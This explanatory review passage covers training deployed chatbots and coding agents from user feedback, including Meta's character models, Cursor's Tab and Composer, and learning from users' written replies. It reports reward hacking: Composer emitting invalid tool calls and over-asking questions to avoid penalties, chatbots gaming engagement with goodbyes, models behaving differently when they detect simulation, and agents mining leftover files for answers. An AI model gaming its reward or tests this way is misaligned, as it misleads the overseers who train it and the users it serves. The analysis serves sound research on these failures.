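Multiplying Meta's eight results would give a total gain of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth, but totals calculated this way can overstate the improvement. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, ran eight rounds of A/B tests on the instructions given to Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and kept the best-scoring candidate each time. Multiplying the winners' results gave a 29.4% rise in the share of users who returned the next day. But the best-scoring candidate often wins partly by luck, and correcting for this reduced the gain to 13.2%. The bias may be smaller in Meta's figures because they include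 a version that failed.

### The version that failed

Version 12 looked like the best yet by the reward model's scores, which were higher for its replies than for the previous version's in 70.7% of users' conversations. But in the live test, breadth didn't change and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the chat model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. The same comparison on internal testers' conversations gave only 43.7%, which was one warning sign. The models that predicted users' behaviour didn't reveal the problem, since their scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12.

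The team then decided to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%, because they had come to regard a very high figure as suspicious.

The results don't support such a precise limit. The paper says that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 exceeded it at 68.1% and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 was also above the limit and did well. The gap between users' and internal conversations distinguishes version 12 from the others more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12, compared with 11 for version 14. However, neither rule has been tested much, because there has been only one failure.

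The paper also attributes the failure to emojis, reporting that their use spiked in versions 11 and 12 before the team corrected it. But its appendix shows emojis in about 16% and 17% of those versions' replies, down from 20% in version 10, so emojis are a doubtful explanation.

### Following a character's instructions

Users can design their own characters, so the model has to follow a description such as "a sarcastic pirate who never gives advice." Nie and colleagues report that the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, and the score on IFEval, a general test of following instructions, rose from 59.2% to 84.8%.

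Nearly all of this improvement happened before launch. By version 7, violations had fallen to 7.5% and the IFEval score had reached 84.8%. The improvement therefore came from annotators, who deliberately tested whether characters stayed in role, marked violations and rewrote bad replies. It is not evidence that a model follows instructions better after learning from the public. On a broader set of test conversations covering all 15 versions, violations fell less, from about 27% to 16%.

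The IFEval gain was also partly a recovery. Meta's general-purpose model of the same size scored 87.5%, so the character model was at first much worse at following instructions and then nearly caught up. Some other skills declined after launch. The score on MBPP, a test of basic programming, fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14. A test of how much people chat with characters would probably not detect this decline.

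### Why annotators remained the main source of reward

A company with millions of users might be expected to rely on their reactions. Besides finding those reactions noisy, Nie and colleagues preferred annotators' choices as the main reward because they could control which replies people compared and how carefully they did so. They also found four problems with training directly on users' behaviour:

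- Users tend not to rate a clarifying question, but do rate the final answer. A model trained on thumbs-up ratings therefore prefers long answers to useful questions.
- Users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and goodbyes are common. Han and colleagues found the same pattern with hearts.
- Rates of positive feedback differ between activities. A reward model can score well by recognising romantic role-play or image requests, without judging the reply at all.
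- A user may be reacting to earlier messages, not the latest one.

The team therefore used only two behavioural predictions, whether the user would continue and whether they would give a thumbs-up. It used them only to help rank candidate replies for the chat model to imitate. Ranking limits the damage a flawed reward can do because it can select only from replies that the existing models already produce, whereas reinforcement learning can keep pushing the model towards whatever scores well.

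An experiment on Ash with simulated users supports this caution. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using one combined reward. Reinforcement learning lengthened the chatbot's replies from 116 to 253 words without adding much content. When the chatbot was instead trained on pairs of its own best and worst replies, the predicted gain in returning users was about the same, and training took about a seventeenth of the computing time.

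Annotators' choices are noisy too. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair in a sample. Training a reward model on those judgments raised its accuracy from about 67% to 71% on pairs where all three agreed, but its accuracy on individual judgments stayed close to 60%. Annotators were also choosing the more *engaging* reply, so their judgments gave the team more control over the data without changing the goal.

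Controlling the reward model does not remove every bias. In one test, the team deleted all emojis from replies before scoring them, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chat model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. The team now cleans the training conversations as well.

### From engagement to benefit

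CharacterFlywheel's A/B tests show that a new version led people to use the characters more, but not whether those people enjoyed the time, felt better afterwards or would have preferred to spend it differently. Nie and colleagues describe the product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but report no measure of users' well-being.

Even as a measure of use, depth can mislead, because it leaves out anyone who didn't engage. Suppose 50 people send ten messages each and another 50 send two, an average of six. If a new version drives away half of the light users and changes nothing else, the average rises by 22%, to 7.3, even though people send fewer messages in total. Breadth would fall, so readers need both measures to interpret a change. Breadth rose alongside Meta's largest depth gains, so a loss of light users is a less likely explanation for them.

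The case for training on engagement rests on the assumption, stated in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), that people who find a chatbot captivating will talk to it for longer and come back more often. This is plausible for entertainment, but people also keep talking when something annoys them. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used public conversations with Meta's BlenderBot to choose the best of 20 candidate replies. When they chose the reply most likely to get an answer, people did not prefer the results to the original chatbot's, and the share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%. When they instead chose replies likely to produce a joyful answer of at least five words, people did prefer the results, and controversial replies fell to 8.5%. BlenderBot was a much smaller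 model than Meta's current ones, but CharacterFlywheel also uses a prediction of whether the user will continue the conversation.

Users of Microsoft's earlier chatbot Zo who had the longest conversations came back for fewer conversations, according to *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024). This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to measure return visits separately from conversation length.

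A week may also be too short to reveal what people gain from a chatbot. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial with 2,028 UK adults. The researchers adjusted Llama 3.1 70B, the model on which Meta built its characters, to act either more like a friend or more like a tool. In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, people's sadness at ending their conversations grew, and it grew faster with the friendlier versions.

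After four weeks, the friendlier versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, and people had not found them more helpful. About 23% of all participants came to like the AI less while becoming sadder to part from it. The trial set how often people talked to the AI, so it can't show how much they would have used it by choice. But it shows that a preference measured in the first few days can overstate how much people will like a model later, and that people can grow more attached to a model without benefiting from it.

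*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models people whose choices in the moment conflict with what they actually want. In that model, some changes that increase engagement make users happier and others make them less happy, so a platform that measures only engagement can't tell which kind it has made. Some changes in the model steadily increase use until people suddenly quit.

One response is to train on several kinds of behaviour at once. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues trained a model to predict 39 user behaviours on Ash, including returning, complaining, agreeing and gaining an insight. In simulations, rewarding agreement alone raised the predicted return rate nearly as much as rewarding a mix of 26 behaviours, but users disclosed less in each message. Rewarding long messages led users to express more distress. The mix avoided most of these side effects, and the team chose it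 over a version that had a higher predicted return rate but made users write less.

In a three-week live test with about 6,700 users in each group, a chatbot trained on the mix raised the share who returned the next day by 2.15 percentage points and the share who returned after a week by 2.6 points. Users expressed more insight and positive feeling. They also agreed with the chatbot more often, which could mean it had become either more helpful or more flattering.

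The team did not measure whether users' depression improved, because questionnaires are hard to administer on that scale and many people don't complete them. The team cites earlier research in which Ash users who engaged more also improved more. This could be because the chatbot helps, or because people who are already recovering find it easier to keep using it.

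## Updating a deployed model several times a day

Meta released its character models about three to six weeks apart. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has updated two of its systems every few hours. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. Composer is an agent that carries out plain-language requests by reading files, editing code and running commands on its own. Cursor described its live training of Tab in September 2025 and of Composer in March 2026. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August. It renamed the editor Grok Build in November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

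### When to show a suggestion

Cursor Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion, and wrong suggestions are distracting. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) point out in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that even a perfect model sometimes couldn't know what the programmer will do next, and should show nothing in those cases.

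One way to achieve this is to add a filter that estimates the chance of acceptance and hides weak suggestions. An outside analysis from 2022, which the Tab team cites, found that GitHub Copilot had such a filter. It used 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing when the score fell below 15%. The Tab team wanted the model itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so they put the decision into its reward:

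- +0.75 if the user accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the user rejects it
- 0 if the model shows nothing

If p is the chance that the user will accept, showing the suggestion has this expected reward:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 20% chance of being accepted has an expected reward of −0.05, so the model does better by showing nothing. At 40%, the expected reward is +0.15, so the model should show the suggestion. The break-even point is 25%, and developers can move it to any threshold t by setting the reward to 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. If rejections carried no penalty, even a suggestion with a 1% chance of acceptance would be worth showing, and training would produce a model that interrupts constantly.

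Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. It accounts for the size of the suggestion, since otherwise a closing bracket would get the same reward as a ten-line function. It also accounts for the chance that Tab will jump to another place in the code and make more suggestions there.

### From rewards to new weights

To raise the average reward, the team uses a policy gradient, a formula for the direction in which to change the weights:

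∇J(θ) = E[∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the state of the user's code, and a for the model's action, either a particular suggestion or none. π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s, R is the reward, and J is the average reward. ∇ means the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest, and E means an average over users' situations and the model's own actions.

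For each suggestion, the developers work out how to change the weights to make it more likely. They multiply that change by the reward and average the results. An accepted suggestion pushes the weights towards repeating it, while a rejected one pushes them the other way with a third of the strength. Showing nothing has a reward of 0, so it doesn't change the weights directly, but it still becomes more likely when users reject suggestions. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to 1, so lowering some raises others.

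The method needs on-policy data because the average has to cover the current model's actions. Suppose that at one point in a file, the old checkpoint wrote suggestion X 90% of the time and suggestion Y 10% of the time, and an update has reversed those odds. A log of 1,000 old suggestions contains 900 reactions to X and 100 to Y. An update computed from this log would mostly reflect what users thought of X, which the model now seldom writes. The developers could reweight the log, as Ackermann and colleagues do with comparisons, but then the 100 reactions to Y would count as 900. A suggestion that the old checkpoint never made would have no reactions to reweight.

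The team therefore releases each new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions before computing the next update. In September 2025, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, so about 25 to 33 million arrived during each cycle, although many would not have led to a visible suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain called the approach unusual and wrote that most other providers trained on fixed datasets or labels from paid annotators and released a new model every few months.

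### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions stayed almost the same, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and users would accept about 303. Rejections would fall from 700 to about 487. Programmers got roughly the same amount of accepted help with fewer interruptions, as the reward was designed to achieve.

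The post gives no margins of error and does not describe how Cursor made the comparison. It also does not separate the effect of live training from any other differences between the two models.

RLinf, a team that develops open-source software for reinforcement learning, tried to reproduce the method. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a modified version of Continue, an open-source coding assistant. It reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection when the user makes another edit or lets ten seconds pass. (A programmer who stops to read a long suggestion could therefore register as rejecting it.)

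However, the team lacked enough real users, so a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the completions from 0 to 10. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 Python examples, and its average score on 1,000 other examples rose from 4.5 to 6.9. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.5. This suggests that the training algorithm works with a single response per request. It doesn't replicate Cursor's result, because no users accepted or rejected the completions, and the model may have improved partly by learning what DeepSeek-V3.1 scores highly.

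### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is harder to train this way than Tab, because a request can lead to dozens of actions and the user may never press an accept button. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Data pipelines turn billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
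3. The training system calculates how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. The team runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests to look for significant regressions. One of them is CursorBench, built from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.
5. If the results are good, the team releases the checkpoint to users of Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model, and the cycle starts again.

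Moving a large model to the servers that answer users could easily take up much of that time. In Sequoia Capital's spring 2026 podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which runs Composer's servers, says the companies avoid this by sending only the changes to the model's weights. The weights of Composer 2 take up about a terabyte, but a training step changes relatively little, so the transfer usually takes under a minute.

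Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in A/B tests and reported these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

These gains are small. For example, if they are relative changes and 80% of edits survived before, about 82% would survive afterwards. Small gains can still be worthwhile when a team can try for another the same day, but the post doesn't report how many checkpoints and users these figures are based on, or their margins of error.

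Surviving code is better evidence than an accepted suggestion, because it reflects what the programmer did later. Cursor also tests changes to the software around the model using a version of this measure called the Keep Rate, which is the share of an agent's code that remains after fixed periods. But a model can raise the share of its edits that survive by making only safe ones, just as Tab raised its acceptance rate partly by making fewer suggestions. The A/B results don't show how often Composer made an edit, so they can't rule this out.

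### Why most of the training is still simulated

Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments, copies of a codebase and its tools with no real user present. Jackson and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so a model trained this way faces unfamiliar conditions when it is released. Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that models sometimes detect a simulated environment and behave differently in it.

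Even so, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits the model's abilities to further pretraining on code and large-scale reinforcement learning in simulation. The two kinds of reinforcement learning differ in several ways:

| | Simulated training | Live training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each task | Several, for example 16 | One |
| Source of the reward | Checks of the code's correctness and style, and of the model's behaviour | Users' reactions |
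| Age of the data | Can be a few updates old | From the current checkpoint, or nearly so |
| Cost of a bad attempt | Computing time | A real user's time |
| Starting point | Can begin with a model nobody would want to use | Needs a model people already want to use |

Repeated attempts at the same task give a much clearer signal than one user's reaction. Composer 2's simulated training compares each attempt's reward with the average for all attempts at that task. Suppose a model tries a task 16 times and succeeds 12 times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.75, so a success counts as +0.25 and a failure as −0.75. On a harder task with only two successes, the average is 0.125, so a success counts as +0.875. A live user reacts to only one attempt, and may be happy because the task was easy. Cursor compensates by using very large batches, in which such differences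 tend to average out.

Live training is inefficient because it needs large batches and fresh data. In simulation, the system keeps training while the model attempts new tasks, although it then learns from slightly outdated attempts. Cassano said that in live training, expensive processors sit idle for long periods while reactions come in. He also said Cursor can't use the method to build a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so would give it no feedback. Dzhulgakov called live training a cherry on top, which is consistent with the modest A/B results.

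### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer raised its reward in ways they hadn't intended. Both resemble Tab showing nothing, although that was a deliberate part of Tab's design. In both systems, when an attempt has a negative expected reward, any action that reliably scores 0 is an improvement.

The first loophole involved tool calls, the commands by which Composer reads a file or runs a program. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, presumably because it looked like faulty data. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This could happen without anything like a human plan, because attempts with valid calls mostly earned negative rewards on hard tasks and became less likely. Invalid calls never earned a penalty, so their share could grow. The team fixed the problem by counting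 invalid calls as negative examples. The post doesn't describe how they discovered it.

The second was harder to recognise because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could earn no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Suppose an edit that the user keeps earns +1, one that the user undoes earns −1, and a question earns 0. If an edit has a 30% chance of being kept, its expected reward is −0.4, so asking earns more even if the request was clear.

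A good assistant asks when a request is ambiguous, but this reward did not penalise asking too often, and the share of responses containing edits fell steeply. The team noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, though they don't describe the change.

A test suite could miss this second problem if it tested only for the opposite error. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists one test for over-eager editing, which checks how the model handles questions that call for no change to the code. A model that avoids editing would do well on it. The report also lists a test of how the model handles ambiguous prompts. Developers need to pair such tests with clear requests on which asking a question counts as a failure.

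### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, because every step from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. Each attempted hack therefore helps identify a flaw in the system.

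Live training offers fewer shortcuts that depend on a task being artificial, because a programmer who asks for a new feature hasn't hidden the answer somewhere on the computer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes training tasks in which the company deletes a feature from a working program and asks the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party library's interface.

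Cursor's two live examples give the argument less support. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but the pipeline discarded those examples before the annoyance could affect the reward. The team found the problem with clarifying questions by watching a statistic. The post doesn't mention complaints in either case. Hacks in simulation don't necessarily stay hidden either, since Cursor found the ones in Composer 2.5's training with automated monitoring tools. The evidence therefore suggests that hacks come to light when somebody examines the model's behaviour separately from its reward, whether the users are real or simulated.

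User feedback can also miss failures that users don't notice. Suppose a programmer asks Composer to stop a program from crashing, and it adds code that hides the error without fixing the cause. The program runs, the programmer keeps the edit and nobody complains. Both of Cursor's measures of user satisfaction would improve, and training would make such edits more common. If the hidden error corrupts some records and the programmer finds out two weeks later, a team that releases a checkpoint every five hours could have released 67 by then.

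Kongsilp's simulated airline customers had the same difficulty and thanked an assistant for cancellations it had never made. Users may even like reward-hacking behaviour. Meta's assistant learned to keep saying goodbye because real people responded to its goodbyes with heart reactions.

As Jackson and colleagues write, raising the reward must produce a better model if the reward "truly captures what users want", but reward hacking occurs where it doesn't. Outsiders can't check how well Cursor's reward captures what users want, because the company hasn't published it and Cassano declined to discuss it on the podcast.

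### When a task lasts for hours

In March 2026, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, because most of its tasks were short. Jackson and colleagues expected agents to take on longer jobs in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. Longer jobs undermine the five-hour cycle, because a checkpoint that works for eight hours will have been replaced by the time the user sees the result.

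Learning only from tasks that finish within a short update cycle would skew the data. If half of all tasks took 30 minutes and half took eight hours, the model would learn nothing from the long ones, where mistakes waste the most time. The team could instead wait for long tasks to finish before updating the model. Cassano said that Cursor was shortening the cycle while it worked out stable training settings, and would have to lengthen it again as tasks got longer.

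Longer tasks also produce fewer reactions. A programmer who might judge eight one-hour tasks in a working day will judge only one that takes eight hours. This makes it harder to collect the large batches needed, and even harder to adapt Composer to particular organisations, as Cursor also plans to do, because each organisation would supply only a small part of the data.

Jackson and colleagues expect the remaining feedback to be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This is plausible when the result is easy to check, such as a page that loads or a program that runs twice as fast. But a larger result takes longer to review. A programmer who would read a ten-line edit closely may only try out a 3,000-line one, so more failures could go unnoticed.

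Even an accurate verdict gives little information about which parts of the work were good. Suppose an agent makes 200 tool calls, one of them to a tool that doesn't exist, and still completes the task. If the final reward applies to every action, training will reinforce the mistaken call along with the 199 sensible ones. When Composer runs out of room for text during a long task, it summarizes its work and continues from the summary. In simulated training, the final reward applies to every summary as well as every action.

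For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise kind of feedback. The training system inserts a short hint, such as a list of available tools, at the point where the model went wrong. With the hint in its context, the same model assigns a lower probability to the wrong tool call and a higher one to a valid call. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those it produced with the hint, for that turn only. Cursor reports using this method for behaviours ranging from coding style to communication, but gives no figures for how much it helped. Cursor doesn't mention live training in its announcement of Composer 2.5, so it is unclear how much, if any, of the model's improvement came from the five-hour cycle.

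Users' reactions can also guide training without serving as the reward. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor describes a slower loop that starts with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, written comments, A/B tests and reports from the company's own engineers. Staff classify the weaknesses this feedback reveals and use them to write new tests and harder training tasks. The model then practises those tasks in simulation, where it can make many attempts and automated tests can check the result. This loop takes longer than five hours, but it can still use a reaction that arrives a day late.

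## Learning from what users write back

Cursor's live training turns each reaction into a number, which records how good an answer was but not what was wrong with it. A written reply often conveys both. If a user answers a draft email with "Rewrite this in a formal tone", the reply shows that the draft fell short and that its tone should change. A language model can usually act on such a reply within the conversation. Several research teams have tried to make the improvement permanent by changing the model's weights so that it writes the better answer the first time.

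### Scoring the same answer twice

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use the user's own reply much as Cursor used hints to train Composer 2.5. They call the method self-distillation, because the model learns from a better-informed version of itself:

1. The model answers a request, and the user replies.
2. The system adds the reply to the original request, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
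3. The model does not write a new answer. It calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of the old one.
4. Training raises the probability of tokens that the reply made more likely and lowers the probability of those it made less likely.

The signal for each token is the difference between two log-probabilities:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here x is the conversation before the answer, o is the user's reply, y_i is the answer's i-th token, y_<i is the sequence of tokens before it, and π is the probability the model assigns.

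In the paper's example, a user writes "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 80% | 90% | +0.12 |
| , | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| water | 50% | 40% | −0.22 |
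| is | 90% | 88% | −0.02 |
| wet | 95% | 94% | −0.01 |

Nearly all the penalty falls on the comma, where the model should have stopped. The later words follow naturally from the comma, so their probabilities barely change. A thumbs-down would instead penalize the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

Training then uses A_i where Cursor Tab's formula uses the reward, so every token has its own reward. This requires no annotator, reward model or second answer, but it only works if the model can use a correction given in conversation. Otherwise, it can't learn from the user's reply.

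Many replies have nothing to do with the previous answer. In examples that Kleine Buening and colleagues examined, such replies produced signals close to zero. For instance, when a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the email's tokens remained about as likely as before. Words such as "Hey" and "Quick" received strongly negative signals when another user asked for a more formal email.

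### When the method serves the user's interests

Kleine Buening and colleagues also ask whether this training maximises the user's reward, meaning how much the user values an answer. They show a connection under two assumptions, which they describe as idealised. The first is about users:

p(o | x, y) ∝ p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o))

The chance that a user sends reply o after answer y depends on how common that reply is in such conversations, multiplied by an exponential of the reward r. The second assumption is about the model:

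π(y | x, o) ∝ π(y | x) · p(o | x, y)

On seeing the reply, the model should update its probabilities exactly as Bayes' rule requires, by favouring answers that would have made this reply likely. Real models only approximate this. If both assumptions hold, the average signal for a whole answer is:

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Z is the average of exp(r(x, y, o)) over the replies that users commonly send in that situation. Kleine Buening and colleagues treat log Z as a normalisation term, but it can differ from one answer to another. Suppose answer B is worth one point more to the user than answer A, whatever the user replies. Both r and log Z are one point higher for B, so the signal is the same for both answers. Even in the idealised case, therefore, the method maximises the user's reward only if log Z is about equal for all the answers. The derivation offers some intuition for why the method could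 work, but the evidence that it does has to come from experiments.

### Results on logged conversations

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on WildFeedback, the set of WildChat conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of feedback. About 14,000 conversations contained at least one follow-up message. These gave around 50,000 interactions, each with a conversation, an answer and a reply. The table shows the models' scores before and after training. ArenaHard's hard prompts are mostly maths and coding problems, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

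| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B, supervised | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, preference-trained | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

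Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 is much larger than any other. The team chose the learning rate by trying four values on that model and then used the same rate for the rest, which may have favoured Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B also lost 13% of its score on the hard prompts. Most of the other changes are small. For example, Olmo's gains on IFEval amount to one or two more correct answers out of 541 prompts.

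The logs were not ideal for this method because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the models were learning from complaints about other models' mistakes. This made the data off-policy, and the team could not correct for it because they did not have the original models' probabilities. The gains did not come from copying GPT, since Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9 when the team trained it to imitate the logged answers.

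Choosing conversations that contained user feedback helped. When trained on a random WildChat sample of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) got worse results with the same method in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 15,000 of the user reactions that Peng and colleagues had collected from WildChat. The model's AlpacaEval score fell from 44.5 to 41.8, and it also did worse on IFEval, MMLU-Pro and a comparison with the logged answers. A 14-billion-parameter Ministral model declined on all four tests too. The two teams used different conversations, and Li and colleagues trained a small set of added weights. They also used the method as a baseline for their own, so they may have tuned it less carefully. But the drops were many times larger than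 the variation between runs. So whether training on raw replies helps or harms a model seems to depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

### Adapting to one user

Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained models on the replies of one user at a time, using a language model to simulate the user. One simulated user preferred concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges, more than 95%. When the user's preferences flipped after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style. In another run, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 exchanges for each, and kept the earlier ones.

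These users were unusually helpful, responding to every answer and commenting only on the preference under test. In the summary experiment, the same model played both the user and the judge, and the judge had instructions to ignore factual errors.

Li and colleagues compared the usefulness of replies from simulated and real users. They had an AI judge check whether the first reply in each conversation was relevant, explained a problem, and was specific enough to act on. In the benchmark MemoryBench, 97% of simulated users' replies passed, compared with 50% of replies from real WildChat users. After the researchers matched the two sets by task type, the figures were 97% and 54%. Results from simulated users therefore probably overstate how quickly a model would learn from real ones.

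### Turning replies into votes and hints

OpenClaw is an open-source AI assistant that runs on a user's own computer. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system that trains the model behind it during use. Four parts run independently:

- A server answers requests with the current weights.
- The users' devices carry out the assistant's actions and send back replies and the results of commands.
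- A judge, which is also a language model, interprets what came back.
- A trainer updates the weights and passes them to the server at set points.

No part waits for another, so users can keep working while the judge assesses earlier answers and the trainer learns from them.

The judge extracts up to two signals from each reply, a vote and a hint. The vote is +1 if the answer seems to have succeeded, −1 if it seems to have failed, and 0 if the reply is unclear. The system can collect several votes and take the majority. If the reply contains a useful correction, the judge also writes a hint of one to three sentences. For example, "thanks, looks good" gives a vote of +1 and no hint, while "you should have checked the file first" gives a vote of −1 and a hint to check the file.

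Votes are available for most answers but contain little information, whereas hints are rarer and more detailed. Wang and colleagues therefore combine them in one loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = w_vote · L_vote + w_hint · L_hint

Both weights are set to 1. The first term works like ordinary reinforcement learning, with the vote as the reward. The second compares the model's probabilities with and without the hint, much as Kleine Buening and colleagues do with the whole reply, but at each position it covers the token the model wrote and several others it was likely to write.

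Two safeguards limit the damage from a bad hint. The judge writes three candidate hints, and the system picks the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. The system also caps the size of the difference in log-probability. The cap was 1 in the experiments with OpenClaw, so the comma in the "YES or NO" example would count as −1 instead of −3.00.

The judge also has fixed rules for some ambiguous cases. It counts every request for a change as a failure and a user who moves on as a success. The second rule could reward the polite goodbyes that misled Kongsilp's system.

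### How quickly OpenClaw-RL learned

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users working on school maths problems. A student wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading comments, and a teacher wanted warm ones. The researchers measured success with simple rules: no bold text or numbered lists for the student, at least 100 tokens for the teaching assistant, and phrases such as "well done!" for the teacher. Users never mentioned their preference in their first message, and the researchers counted it as learned once the model's first response met the rule in three sessions in a row.

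The table shows the average number of sessions this took over five trials with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Mem0 and Cognee are memory systems that store notes instead.

| Method | Three users sharing a model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

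Votes and hints together worked better than either alone. But when each user had a separate model, training the weights was no faster than storing notes, so the main advantage of training was that requests didn't have to include notes.

Sharing a model made training faster. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others. A simpler explanation is that a shared model trains on all three users' sessions, so it gets more updates for each session any one user holds.

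With a 32-billion-parameter model, learning took about 12.5 sessions when the system chose the hint that changed the model least, and 16.1 when it chose at random. It took 15.8 with votes alone, so random hints were no better than none. With the smaller model, learning took 10.3 sessions when the system compared the four most likely tokens at each position, 20.2 when it compared two, and 31.0 when it compared only the token the model had written. In a separate maths experiment, answers generated without the cap on log-probabilities kept getting longer until half of them hit the length limit, compared with a fifth when the cap was in place.

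These results show that the system can teach a model simple habits of style, but not that it improves the work, since a grading comment can pass the 100-token test with padding. The student's role is also unclear. Wang and colleagues describe a student trying to hide the use of AI, but their printed instructions tell the simulated student to ask for help with learning and not to ask the AI to hide its help.

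### Deciding how widely a correction applies

The student, the teaching assistant and the teacher could share a model because their different preferences applied to different tasks. If two teachers had wanted opposite styles of comment, the model could not have suited both without some information about which teacher was asking.

Developers can limit a stored note to one person or project, but not a change in shared weights. If training teaches a shared model one accountant's rule about fiscal quarters, the model may also apply the rule to payroll returns and to other accountants' clients.

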